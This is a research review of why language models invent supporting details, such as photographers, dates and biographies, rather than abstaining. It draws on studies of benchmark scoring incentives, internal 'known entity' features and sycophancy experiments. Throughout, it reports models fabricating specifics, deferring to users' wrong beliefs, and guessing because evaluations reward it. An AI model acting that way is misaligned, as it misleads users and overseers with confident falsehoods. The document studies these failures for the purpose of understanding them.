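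## Why models answer in detail instead of abstaining

Models sometimes invent details even when the prompt allows them not to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and telling it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls. When asked for the title of his doctoral dissertation, three chatbots each gave a different wrong title.

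The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explain this in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge body of text, which makes some errors very hard to avoid. In post-training, developers turn the model into a chatbot, and the errors persist because most tests reward guessing. *Nature* published a later version of the theory in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues.

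### From judging statements to writing them

The pretraining argument compares writing a statement with judging whether one is valid. Suppose every plausible statement on some subject is either valid or an error, and the training text contains only valid ones. Kalai and colleagues build a classifier from the probability that the trained model writes each statement. Half the statements in its test come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. If there are *E* possible errors, the classifier accepts any statement the model would write with probability above 1/*E* and rejects the rest.

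The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and each implies something about the model's writing:

1. It accepts an error. Any particular error makes up 1/(2*E*) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/*E*. The model therefore writes the accepted errors more than twice as often as they occur in the test.
2. It rejects a valid statement. If the rejected valid statements make up a share *r* of the training text, they make up *r*/2 of the test. A calibrated model, one whose probabilities match the training text in the relevant way, also devotes a share *r* of its own writing to statements below the threshold. Few of these can be valid. There are only *V* valid statements, and those below the threshold have a probability of at most 1/*E* each, so together they account for at most *V*/*E*. The remainder must be errors.

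Adding the two cases gives

share of errors in the model's writing ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − *V*/*E* − δ

where δ measures how far the model is from calibration at the threshold.

The bound can be very close to the model's actual error rate. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday, always gives a date, and spreads its probability evenly over 365 days. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects every date. It is wrong only about the valid date, which makes up half the test, so the bound is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent. The model gives a wrong date 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7 per cent.

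Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities up or down together would improve its predictions. A model that always replies "I don't know" never makes an error, but it predicts the training text badly and has a large δ. The bound therefore doesn't make invention inevitable in a finished chatbot. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed set of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those cover and abstain on everything else.

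### One verdict, many possible names

Kalai and colleagues describe hallucinations as errors in binary classification, but their classifier labels statements, not images, so misclassifying an image still differs from inventing support. Whether the anaconda clip was real is a single yes-or-no question. To avoid crediting the wrong person, a model has to reject every biologist, film-maker and tourist who might plausibly have recorded it.

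A separate result covers questions with exactly one right answer among *C* options and no way to abstain. The error rate on these questions is at least 2(1 − 1/*C*) times the misclassification rate of the best classifier of this type. The multiplier is 1 with two options and almost 2 with 365. If real and fake pictures are equally common, a model with no relevant information will be right about half the time when it judges whether a picture is real, but almost never when it names the photographer.

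The theory counts an answer with one or more falsehoods as a single error, so it doesn't measure wrong verdicts and wrong names separately. If a clip is fake and John Smith didn't make it, "The clip is genuine" and "The clip is fake, and John Smith made it" would each count as one error. The 2025 version acknowledges that it would be natural to consider the number of errors in longer answers.

### Facts that appear only once

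The theory also predicts which details a pretrained model will get wrong most often. A model can learn spelling and grammar from patterns across many examples, but it can't infer a person's birthday that way. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

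The facts a model has seen can help predict its errors, by reasoning that comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many items appear only once in a sample, many more are probably missing from it. Capitals of countries appear often in training text, and models rarely get them wrong. The name of the person who filmed a viral clip may appear on one web page or none, so questions about provenance should be close to the worst case for errors.

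Confabulation has causes other than rarity. Most publications appear in many places, such as journal websites, CVs and other papers' reference lists, yet models are well known for making up references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Freek Vonk's name is not rare either, at least in articles about giant anacondas, but Grok wrongly connected him to the clip.

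The theory grew out of a framework that Kalai and Vempala introduced in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. According to *Innovation* (2026), a fact in this framework is anything that the source of the training documents can produce, whether or not it is true. If that source included The Jerusalem Post's sponsored article, a model that repeated its story about Vonk's lake expedition would not count as hallucinating.

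### Why a guess beats silence

Pretraining leaves a model without reliable answers to some questions, but a chatbot could still say that it doesn't know. According to Kalai and colleagues, most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right therefore scores 1/365 of a point on average, while an abstention scores zero. The researchers reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

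A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs *L* points and an abstention still scores zero. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

If a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns none, guessing has a positive expected score only when the probability of being right, *p*, is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. Guessing is therefore worthwhile above 50 per cent confidence with a penalty of one point, above 75 per cent with three, and above 90 per cent with nine. The 2025 version gives a penalty of two for the 75 per cent threshold, but its own formula gives three, as does the *Nature* version. With no penalty the threshold is zero, as in NewsGuard's test of fake videos, which counted a refusal as a failure.

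Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked each question alone, then again with the scoring rule and an instruction to guess because errors carried no penalty. The figures are percentages, and the last column shows the score with a one-point penalty.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | −4.8 |
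| o4-mini, question only | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 | −54.9 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 | −59.1 |

When the prompt contained only the question, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. With an added sentence about scoring that left GPT-5-mini free to guess, its correct answers rose by about six percentage points and its wrong answers by about 56. Fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses were right, so abstaining had usually been justified. GPT-5-mini had the same knowledge in both conditions, but the added sentence turned most of its abstentions into wrong answers.

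The researchers also tried a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones. Gemini's accuracy fell from 71 to 61 per cent, while its score with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer rose from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the safeguard, even though it reduces errors.

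Stating the penalty didn't fully solve the problem. Without the safeguard, the four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but when an error cost three or nine points, they all scored below zero, which is worse than if they had replied "I don't know" to every question.

These experiments show what different scoring rules reward, but they don't show that benchmark scores caused models to invent answers during training. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models under different rules. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI released it even though it abstains on most of these questions and loses accuracy by doing so.

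### The cost of four details

Details make an answer more likely to contain an error. Suppose that a chatbot names a photographer, a place, a date and a news outlet, and that each has an 80 per cent chance of being right. If the four are independent, the chance that they are all right is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

so the answer contains at least one false detail 59 per cent of the time. For the whole set to clear a 75 per cent threshold, the chatbot would need to be about 93 per cent sure of each detail. In practice, details about one event are often right or wrong together, as neighbouring claims were in Chakrabarti's texts. That makes a completely correct answer more likely, though it can't raise the chance above 80 per cent. The average number of false details remains 0.8 either way.

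Details that the user didn't ask for are a difficulty for the grading argument. If a grader gives one point only when everything in the answer is right, each extra detail can only lower the expected score. Such a rule rewards guessing the answer to the user's question, but it doesn't reward naming a photographer when the user asked only whether a picture was real.

Volunteering details pays if graders reward them and often fail to check them. Suppose an invented detail earns a point when the grader misses the error and costs *L* points when the grader catches it. If the grader catches it with probability *q*, inventing a detail pays on average when

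1 − *q* > *qL*, or *q* < 1/(1 + *L*)

If each false detail that graders catch loses three points, inventing details scores better than abstaining when graders catch fewer than a quarter of them. Real details attached to the wrong subject are harder to catch than fabricated ones, so training with such graders would favour misattached details.

Some evidence suggests that graders behave this way. WildBench, the one benchmark of the ten that gives partial credit for "I don't know", uses language models to grade answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair one with problems such as "factual errors, hallucinations" gets 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues point out that an honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer with invented details. They also cite a finding that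 language models used as graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics.

This evidence comes from benchmarks, but companies also train chatbots on people's ratings of answers, often through a reward model trained to predict those ratings. A rater who can't check a photographer's name may well prefer an answer that includes one, though the benchmark results can't show whether this happens. Training on human feedback has also reduced some kinds of falsehood, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, according to Kalai and colleagues.

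A model can also give a less precise answer instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", which is much more likely to be right. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) calls giving up detail for reliability "selective abstraction". Grok could have said that the anaconda caption placed the scene in the Amazon, without adding a professor or an expedition. Most benchmarks give no credit for leaving out a doubtful detail.

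### Internal signs that a name is familiar

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some internal sign that it lacks the answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found one in small open models, mainly the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal numbers into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

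The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, and the best of them did so across all four categories. For example, a feature for known names was active on "Yellow Submarine", and one for unknown names was active on "Turquoise Submarine", a made-up Beatles song. The clearest features were in the middle layers.

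Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of these features in the chatbot version of the smaller Gemma model and asked it 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it refuse almost every question, while strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly. Altering the model so that it could no longer represent the "unknown" feature reduced refusals sharply. The researchers could also make the model refuse to answer about a famous basketball player, or invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

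The autoencoders were trained on the base model, the version from before Google trained it as a chatbot, yet the features they found influenced the chatbot's refusals. Ferrando and colleagues infer that post-training used a signal that already existed. The "unknown" feature also seems to interfere with recall, because it weakens the parts of the model that normally carry facts from a name to the end of the prompt, where the answer starts.

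If larger models work in a similar way, they sometimes invent details because the signal is too weak to stop an answer. That would fit the contrast Jung and Gonen found between GPT-OSS's answers to "Does it exist?" and "Where?"

The signal would be much less useful for questions about provenance. The features respond to names in the question, and "Who filmed this?" contains no name. If the model writes "Freek Vonk" in its answer, the name may well count as known because he appears in the training data, but that isn't evidence that he filmed the clip.

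### Models that always write a biography

Newer models vary widely in how readily they abstain when they don't recognise a name. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 36 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, on 4,685 people, tools, papers and other entities. They gave each model a name and a short description, such as a job and field, and asked for about 150 words on what it knew, or the reply "unknown" if it did not recognise the entity. The models answered without searching the web.

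Gemini 3 Flash judged each response. A response counted as recognition only if it contained a specific, correct fact that the answering model could not have guessed or taken from the prompt. Li and Shi call the share of the 36 models that recognise an entity its NameRank. About one model in eight recognised a typical gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Fictional people scored almost zero.

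Some of the models often replied "unknown", while others always produced a confident-looking biography, whether or not they had any correct information. All of them received the same names and the same invitation to decline, so the difference must come from the models. Li and Shi's most extreme examples are entirely made-up biographies of little-known researchers with common names. Some false biographies describe the wrong person, in which case the details are misattached specifics.

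Li and Shi's counts provide a rough estimate that models showing no real knowledge of an entity wrote an answer slightly more often than they replied "unknown". The counts include 84,518 responses that showed recognition and 43,831 that neither showed recognition nor declined. With 36 models and 4,685 entities, there should be 168,660 responses, which leaves about 40,000 refusals. Not all of the 43,831 responses contained inventions, since some were vague or only restated the prompt. The request for about 150 words may also have encouraged longer answers.

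On a separate set of 258 news events from 2021 to 2023, the models declined to answer more often when events were more obscure, but unsupported or empty answers were still more than twice as common as refusals. For the tenth of events with the most-read Wikipedia articles, the models recognised the event in 95 per cent of responses, declined in 1 per cent, and gave an unsupported or empty answer, without showing recognition, in 4 per cent. For the tenth with the least-read articles, they recognised the event in 61 per cent, declined in 12 per cent, and gave an unsupported or empty answer in 27 per cent.

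In another experiment, Li and Shi asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro which of two entities they knew more about, and allowed "neither" as an answer. In 684 pairs of a fictional entity and a real one the model knew, a model chose the fictional one only once. When both were fictional, the models chose "neither" at least 95 per cent of the time. These three models can therefore separate real names from invented ones very well when asked to.

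The models were worse at judging how much they knew about real names. Each model's rankings followed how many of the 36 models recognised a name, but were almost unrelated to how well that model had described the entities it knew. Li and Shi conclude that models report how famous a name is rather than how much they know about it. The comparison is noisy because it relies on one response per name and on which facts the reference answer happened to include.

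The same doubt applies to the features that Ferrando and colleagues found. They sorted names by what the model could recall, but a model usually recalls more about famous names, so the features may partly track fame. A model that decided whether to answer based on fame would abstain on Wilson Brown but still name a well-known biologist as the man behind the camera.

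## Whether invented detail follows the user's belief

Training that rewards guessing would lead a model to invent details no matter who is asking, whereas sycophancy would make the invention depend on the user. Someone who asks "Is this real?" about a spectacular video, or shares it with an excited caption, may seem to hope it is genuine. A sycophantic model might then invent a photographer or an expedition to please them.

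The hypothesis is that a model confabulates more specifics in favour of a belief when the prompt suggests that belief than when a neutral prompt accompanies the same picture. A sycophantic model should therefore also invent evidence that an authentic photograph is fake if the user suspects it is.

"Is this real?" is an ambiguous cue. People ask it when they are hopeful, suspicious or curious, and researchers use it as neutral wording. *Visual Language Models as Zero-Shot Deepfake Detectors* (2025), for example, uses "Is this photo real?" as its simplest prompt. NewsGuard asked both "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each of its fake videos. Grok failed 38 of the 40 tests on videos without a logo, so it must have failed at least 18 of the 20 in which the question raised the possibility of a fake.

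### Rival explanations

Three other explanations could account for some of the same answers. One is that the user asked for details. The Tow Center asked for the place, date and source of each photograph, so a model that made up a photographer was complying with the request, regardless of what the researchers seemed to believe.

A model may also copy a detail from a caption or search result, and it will then appear to agree with whoever wrote the text. The caption of the anaconda video, for example, already placed the snake in the Amazon. The model might give the same detail to a user who openly disbelieved it.

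A model that lacks the answer may guess a likely one, which looks like sycophancy if it happens to match what the user believes. A model with no information of its own can also reasonably treat the user's opinion as evidence, since someone who shares a video, for example, may know where it came from.

Researchers can control for all of these. They can request the same details in every prompt and choose belief cues that contain no names, places or dates to copy. *AfriSyCo* (2026), a test involving African-language content, controls for copying differently, by naming the same suggested answer throughout and separately varying whether the user asserts that it is correct and whether the user asks the model to verify it. Researchers can also measure the rate of ordinary guessing by repeating a neutral prompt many times.

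*BASIL* (2025) controls for the possibility that a model treats a stated belief as evidence. It compares a prompt in which an unnamed person holds a belief with one in which the user holds it. Both prompts contain much the same information, so a larger shift in the model's response to the second points to deference to the user. Even the first prompt may produce some sycophancy, because mentioning only one opinion can suggest that the user shares it.

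### Counting inventions with the verdict held constant

The basic test is to show a model the same picture with three different prompts (a neutral one, "I'm sure this is real" and "I'm sure this is fake") and measure how the verdict and the number of confabulated specifics change. The test pictures should include both real and fake ones, so that the suggested belief is sometimes right.

The total number of inventions isn't enough, because a cue can change it through the verdict alone. Let *p* be the share of answers that call a picture real, and let *r* and *f* be the average numbers of confabulated specifics in answers that call it real and fake. Then

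average inventions per answer = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose that answers calling a picture real contain an average of 1.5 invented details (*r*) and answers calling it fake contain 0.5 (*f*), because a "real" picture seems to need a photographer and a date. With a neutral prompt, the model calls 40 per cent of the pictures real, and the overall average is 0.9 invented details per answer. If a belief cue raises that share to 80 per cent, the average rises to 1.3. The increase comes entirely from the changed verdicts, since answers with a given verdict contain no more invented details than before.

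A rise in *r* itself would be different, because the model would then be inventing more support for the same verdict. The two effects call for different remedies, because a model that held to its verdict under pressure would avoid the extra inventions in the first case but not those from a rise in *r*.

Comparing *r* across prompts can mislead, because the cue moves some pictures into the "real" group that the model would otherwise have called fake, and the model may invent more details about those pictures than about the rest. Researchers could restrict the comparison to pictures that get the same verdict under every prompt. They could also write the start of the answer themselves, for example "Yes, it is real", and vary only the user's message.

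The published experiments cover parts of this design, and most of them measure only agreement.

### Nudges in opposite directions

In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) kept the content of a question fixed and added opposite suggestions from the user, such as "I think maybe it's A" and "I think it's not A". They varied how certain the user sounded and whether the suggestion was a statement, a question or a command. Six models answered 500 items from each of three collections: moral disputes from Reddit, pairs of responses to compare, and contentious yes-or-no questions.

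The researchers picked one answer in each collection as a reference and calculated

*S* = log₁₀ [(share choosing it when nudged towards it + τ) / (share choosing it when nudged away + τ)]

where τ is one millionth and prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means that the direction of the nudge made no difference, and a score of 1 means that the model chose the answer ten times as often when nudged towards it. On the moral disputes, the average was 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, or a little over three times as often, and 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

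Mistral scored 5.97 when a very certain user commanded it to prefer a particular response. The formula can't go much above 6, so this score means that Mistral almost never chose the reference answer when nudged away from it and nearly always chose it when nudged towards it. It doesn't mean that Mistral is millions of times more sycophantic than a neutral model.

More certainty from the user generally led to more agreement. Commands had the most consistent effect, and questions tended to have the least effect. When Llama 4 Scout compared responses, its score rose from 0.28 to 1.83 as commands became more certain, but stayed between about 0 and 0.06 for questions. A bare "Is this real?" is therefore unlikely to cause strong sycophancy, at least in a model that behaves like Llama. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), which is about the effect of adding "right?" to a sentence, cites a similar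 finding that sycophancy rises from question to statement to conviction.

Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes moved away from the user's suggestion. On contentious questions, its score fell to −0.97 when the suggestion was phrased as a very confident question, meaning it chose the reference answer about a tenth as often when nudged towards it as when nudged away from it. A user's belief can therefore influence an answer without making the model agree.

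Telling the models not to be sycophantic had mixed results and made some of them worse. Bhalla and Gligorić had more success with worked examples in which a model considers what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. With these examples, Claude Opus 4.6's score for very certain users fell from 1.40 to 0.02.

The researchers limited every answer to a single token, which left no room for supporting details. Their questions also had no agreed correct answer, so the scores measure how far a user can shift a model's answers, not how often the user makes them wrong.

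### Suggestions about facts

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put about 42,600 questions with definite answers to 14 open-weight models, first alone and then with a correct or incorrect suggestion from the user. They worded the suggestions in 21 ways, varying such things as the user's expertise, confidence and authority over the model.

The wording "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" lowered accuracy the most, from an average of 57 to 28 per cent when X was wrong. Attributing X to an expert lowered it the next most, by 16 percentage points. Both prompts contained the wrong answer, so copying alone can't explain the difference. But the "we" question can be read literally, as asking for the opinion just stated, and Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may change the task.

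Claims of expertise and explicit social pressure made little difference to accuracy, which varied by no more than two percentage points within each of these groups of wordings. Accuracy was about the same when a user added "Do not let me down with a wrong answer" as when a user told the model it needn't be accurate. If pleasing the user were the main influence on models' answers, one might expect such remarks to matter more.

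Wrong suggestions spoiled about 24 to 26 per cent of initially correct answers about people, the arts and sport, but only 13 per cent of those about history. Questions about people, the arts and sport were also harder on average, but the difference remained among questions of similar difficulty, most clearly the easiest ones. This matters for provenance, which often depends on a person's name.

Each answer had to be a word or phrase, so this study also measures only agreement. A model that adopted a wrong name had no space to add invented biographical details about that person.

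### Hints about pictures

Rahman, Anwar and colleagues (2025), in *PENDULUM*, made the same comparison with pictures. They collected 751 images, including camouflaged objects, confusing perspectives and visual puzzles, and wrote 2,003 questions about them. They asked each question neutrally, with a correct hint, and with a wrong hint. For a picture of a dog, the hints were "I see a dog there" and "I see a wolf there". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

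| Model | Neutral | Correct hint | Wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73 | 81 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71 | 82 | 67 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 65 | 80 | 50 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 52 | 61 | 46 |
| Janus Pro 7B | 48 | 69 | 28 |

GPT-5's apparent immunity to wrong hints is doubtful. Its scores with wrong hints match its neutral scores in all six categories of image, yet Rahman and colleagues also report that wrong hints turned 5 per cent of its answers from right to wrong. Both can be true only if the wrong hints corrected about as many answers as they made wrong in every category, and an error in the table is more likely.

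The puzzles had the most extreme results. Qwen solved 43 per cent of them with no hint, all of them with a correct hint and 3 per cent with a wrong one. One puzzle asks for the number of a parking space hidden under a car, and the hint states a number. Qwen evidently repeated whatever answer the hint gave. That could be deference, but using the hint is also reasonable when a model can't solve the puzzle and has no other answer.

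*PENDULUM* shows that a user's words can override what a picture contains. It doesn't test judgements of authenticity or count invented support, because it excluded synthetic images and required short answers in a fixed format.

### Reasoning that changes with the answer

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, came closer to examining support. They tested five models that reason in writing before answering, on questions about clocks, pathology images, mathematical figures and social stereotypes. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly without pressure, then asked them again with a wrong answer from the user. A panel of three of these models judged separately whether the final answer and the reasoning had shifted to the user's answer.

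On average, the models adopted the wrong answer in 58 per cent of cases when the user simply stated it in the same message as the question, and in 24 per cent when the user expressed strong conviction. Bhalla and Gligorić, by contrast, found that certainty increases agreement. Conviction may have lowered the rate here because models treat a plain statement as information and a declaration of certainty as an opinion to check. If so, much of the effect in this experiment is closer to copying than to sycophancy. An excited caption often contains a plain statement of this kind, for example that someone saw a big anaconda in the Amazon.

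The reasoning usually changed along with the answer. Averaged over the five kinds of pressure, Gemini 3 Flash adopted the user's answer 17.0 per cent of the time, and its reasoning changed under pressure 17.9 per cent of the time. For Mistral Small 4, the figures were 59.6 and 61.4 per cent. Because the two rates are so close for each model, it is hard to learn how pressure affects the support a model gives for an answer it keeps.

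Islam and colleagues also gave the models back the reasoning they had written before the user applied any pressure. On the mathematics questions, this corrected 79.2 per cent of the sycophantic answers. The researchers conclude that the altered reasoning causes the wrong answer. The result shows that the answer depends on the reasoning in the input. But the restored reasoning was strong evidence for the correct answer, so it might have corrected the models even if the altered reasoning had justified the wrong answer without causing it.

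The researchers classify where reasoning first goes wrong, and one category is the model's reading of the image. A model that reports seeing something different after hearing the user's opinion has in effect invented visual evidence. Counting such false observations in answers whose verdict stayed the same would directly test the hypothesis, but Islam and colleagues' scores measure whether the reasoning yielded to the user's opinion, not how many false details it contained.

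### Uncertainty or a wish to please

A model that is unsure has more reason to listen to the user. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured this by asking seven models the same multiple-choice questions many times, usually 100. From the share *p* of attempts in which a model chose each option, they calculated the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

which is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it divides its choices equally between two. Then they let the model answer once more from four options, suggested a new wrong option and asked whether it wanted to switch.

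On economics questions, models switched 10.1 per cent of the time when their entropy had been 0 and 37.6 per cent when it had been higher. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 7.0 and 77.2 per cent. The difference was smaller on medical and business questions, but uncertain models always switched more often on average.

Guo and colleagues call switching at zero entropy "pure sycophancy". The label is a little too strong, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 100 times can still be right to reconsider it. But their results show that studies that count every change of answer as sycophancy include many changes that come from uncertainty.

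A model is usually uncertain about who filmed a clip. The picture seldom contains the answer, and Pandey and colleagues found that a small model's inventions about nonexistent things usually changed from one attempt to the next. A user who suggests a name may therefore strongly influence even a model with no particular tendency to flatter. If the user doesn't suggest a name, uncertainty can lead the model to make one up.

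Better evidence that pleasing the user matters comes from changing the model instead of the prompt. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compares ordinary models with versions trained to sound warmer. On plain questions, the warm versions' error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 12.1 points when the user also expressed emotion. Both versions received the same prompts, so copying the user's words is a poor explanation for the wider gap. However, warmth training may also have made the models less certain, and the experiment counts wrong answers rather than invented details.

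### Agreement and praise inside a model

If sycophancy were a single mechanism that also produced invented support, reducing one form of it should reduce the others. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested part of this idea in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, where they distinguished agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true claim, and praising the user. They used sums and simple facts that the models got right when asked neutrally, to avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy.

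The researchers calculated a direction for each behaviour from a model's internal numbers, much as Cox and colleagues did for "yes" and "no". In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for false and true agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat near the end. The direction for praise stayed mostly separate throughout.

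Adding one of these directions to the model's calculations mainly changed the matching behaviour. In Qwen3-30B, the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, and changed other behaviours by about one point at most. Smaller Qwen and Llama models showed a similar pattern. The direction for praise was less selective in Llama 3.1 8B, where it changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9 points.

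The two kinds of agreement may separate partly because the user's claim is true in one and false in the other. The models were able to answer correctly, so the directions could include a signal for truth.

The result for praise is more useful here because it shows that two behaviours grouped under "sycophancy" can vary independently. Invented support might also vary independently of agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues did not examine invented details, but researchers could use their method to do so by strengthening the direction for sycophantic agreement, holding the verdict fixed and counting the confabulated specifics that follow.

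### Neurons associated with false answers

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct claim that the two failures share a mechanism. A neuron in a language model is a small unit of calculation that outputs a single number. The researchers asked six models each trivia question ten times, and for each model selected 1,000 questions it answered correctly every time and 1,000 it answered falsely every time. They measured how much each neuron contributed while the model wrote the key words of an answer, then trained a classifier to predict false answers from as few neurons as possible.

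Classifiers that used fewer than one neuron in a thousand were right 70 to 84 per cent of the time on new trivia questions, compared with 56 to 68 per cent for classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Most also worked on questions about made-up things, but the one for Llama 3.1 8B was right only 43 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance.

Gao and colleagues then set the neurons' activity to levels between zero and three times normal. Increasing it generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), follow misleading text in the prompt, give in to a user's incorrect objection and obey harmful instructions. The researchers infer that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety, which would explain both why a model invents a photographer and why it agrees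 with a mistaken user.

The neurons also predicted false answers in the base models, before their developers turned them into chatbots. That would mean the tendency began before any training on people's ratings, the usual explanation for sycophancy. But the finding doesn't show that the neurons already made the base models defer to users.

The effects weren't uniform. In Gemma 3 4B, agreement with incorrect objections rose and then fell as the researchers increased the activity. They suggest that strong amplification may push a model into states it never normally enters. A change in several behaviours at once could therefore come partly from general disruption.

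Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, checked whether the method identifies a distinct set of neurons. They applied a stricter version to Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of the same model, using three kinds of question. It again predicted false answers, but the selected neurons were not unique. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 correlated above 0.7 with neurons outside the selected set, so the classifier could have picked others carrying much the same information. Four neurons were selected for both trivia and biomedical questions, more than chance would produce, but none was selected for all three kinds.

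Intervening had small effects. Switching off nine neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent. If those neurons promote false answers, one might expect accuracy to rise. The grading counted refusals as wrong, so the drop may reflect more refusals, but the accuracy figures alone aren't enough to tell.

Cavus and colleagues compared neurons across question sets and models, but they did not compare the neurons linked to false answers with those linked to sycophancy. Their results weaken the idea of a small, special group of "hallucination neurons", but they do not refute the claim that some shared activity affects both behaviours. To test that claim more directly, researchers would have to identify the neurons that predict sycophantic answers and compare them with those that predict false ones. Even a large overlap would not show whether a user's belief activates the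 shared neurons when a model describes a picture.

### A formal argument for a shared structure

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, argue that sycophancy and hallucination have the same mathematical form. They describe a model that can either agree with a user's false belief or honestly correct it. Agreement earns approval with probability *p*S, and correction earns it with probability *p*H. The model tries to learn these probabilities, but its two estimates must add up to 1, so if it estimates θ for agreement, it must estimate 1 − θ for correction.

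If the model agrees in a share *a* of its answers, the value of θ that best fits its experience is

θ = *a* × *p*S + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*H)

The learner estimates that agreement earns approval with probability θ and honesty with probability 1 − θ, so it chooses agreement whenever θ is above one half. Suppose that agreement actually earns approval 60 per cent of the time and honesty 80 per cent. A learner that could represent both rates would choose honesty. But if this one always agrees, it sets θ to 0.6, estimates that honesty would succeed only 40 per cent of the time, and continues to agree. If it starts out honest, θ is 0.2 and it stays honest. θ reaches one half when the learner agrees in 75 per cent of its answers, and above that share it favours agreement.

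In this theory, honesty is the only behaviour that can last if honesty earns approval more than half the time and agreement earns approval less than half the time. Rewarding honesty more than agreement isn't enough to make honesty the only lasting behaviour.

Xu and colleagues extend the argument to hallucination by replacing agreement with a fluent falsehood, and honesty with a truthful answer that may be less fluent or admit uncertainty. The equations stay the same, so the shared structure comes from describing both failures as a choice between truth and something that resembles it, and from assuming that the learner puts the two on a single scale. It isn't evidence that one failure causes the other. The approval rates for agreement and fluency can also differ, so a model could show one failure without the other.

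Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the later layers of their models represented true and false agreement differently, which fits awkwardly with the single scale. This doesn't refute the theory, because a model could still confuse the two when learning what earns approval. But the theory's account of hallucination has no variable for the user's belief, so it can't predict whether an excited caption leads to more invented names.

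### What the news cases can show

Chatbots invent supporting details without any obvious encouragement, so invention does not require sycophancy towards the person asking. Full Fact's reporters asked neutral questions and still received details such as the supposed Tel Aviv street in the Glasgow fire video. When a user asked Grok only for the year of the Gaza pictures, it also mentioned a Yemeni hospital.

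Full Fact's prompts were less neutral than they sounded, because the links in them could have given a chatbot the poster's claim. Some answers may reflect deference to that claim, or copying, but neither easily explains the street in Tel Aviv unless a post had mentioned it.

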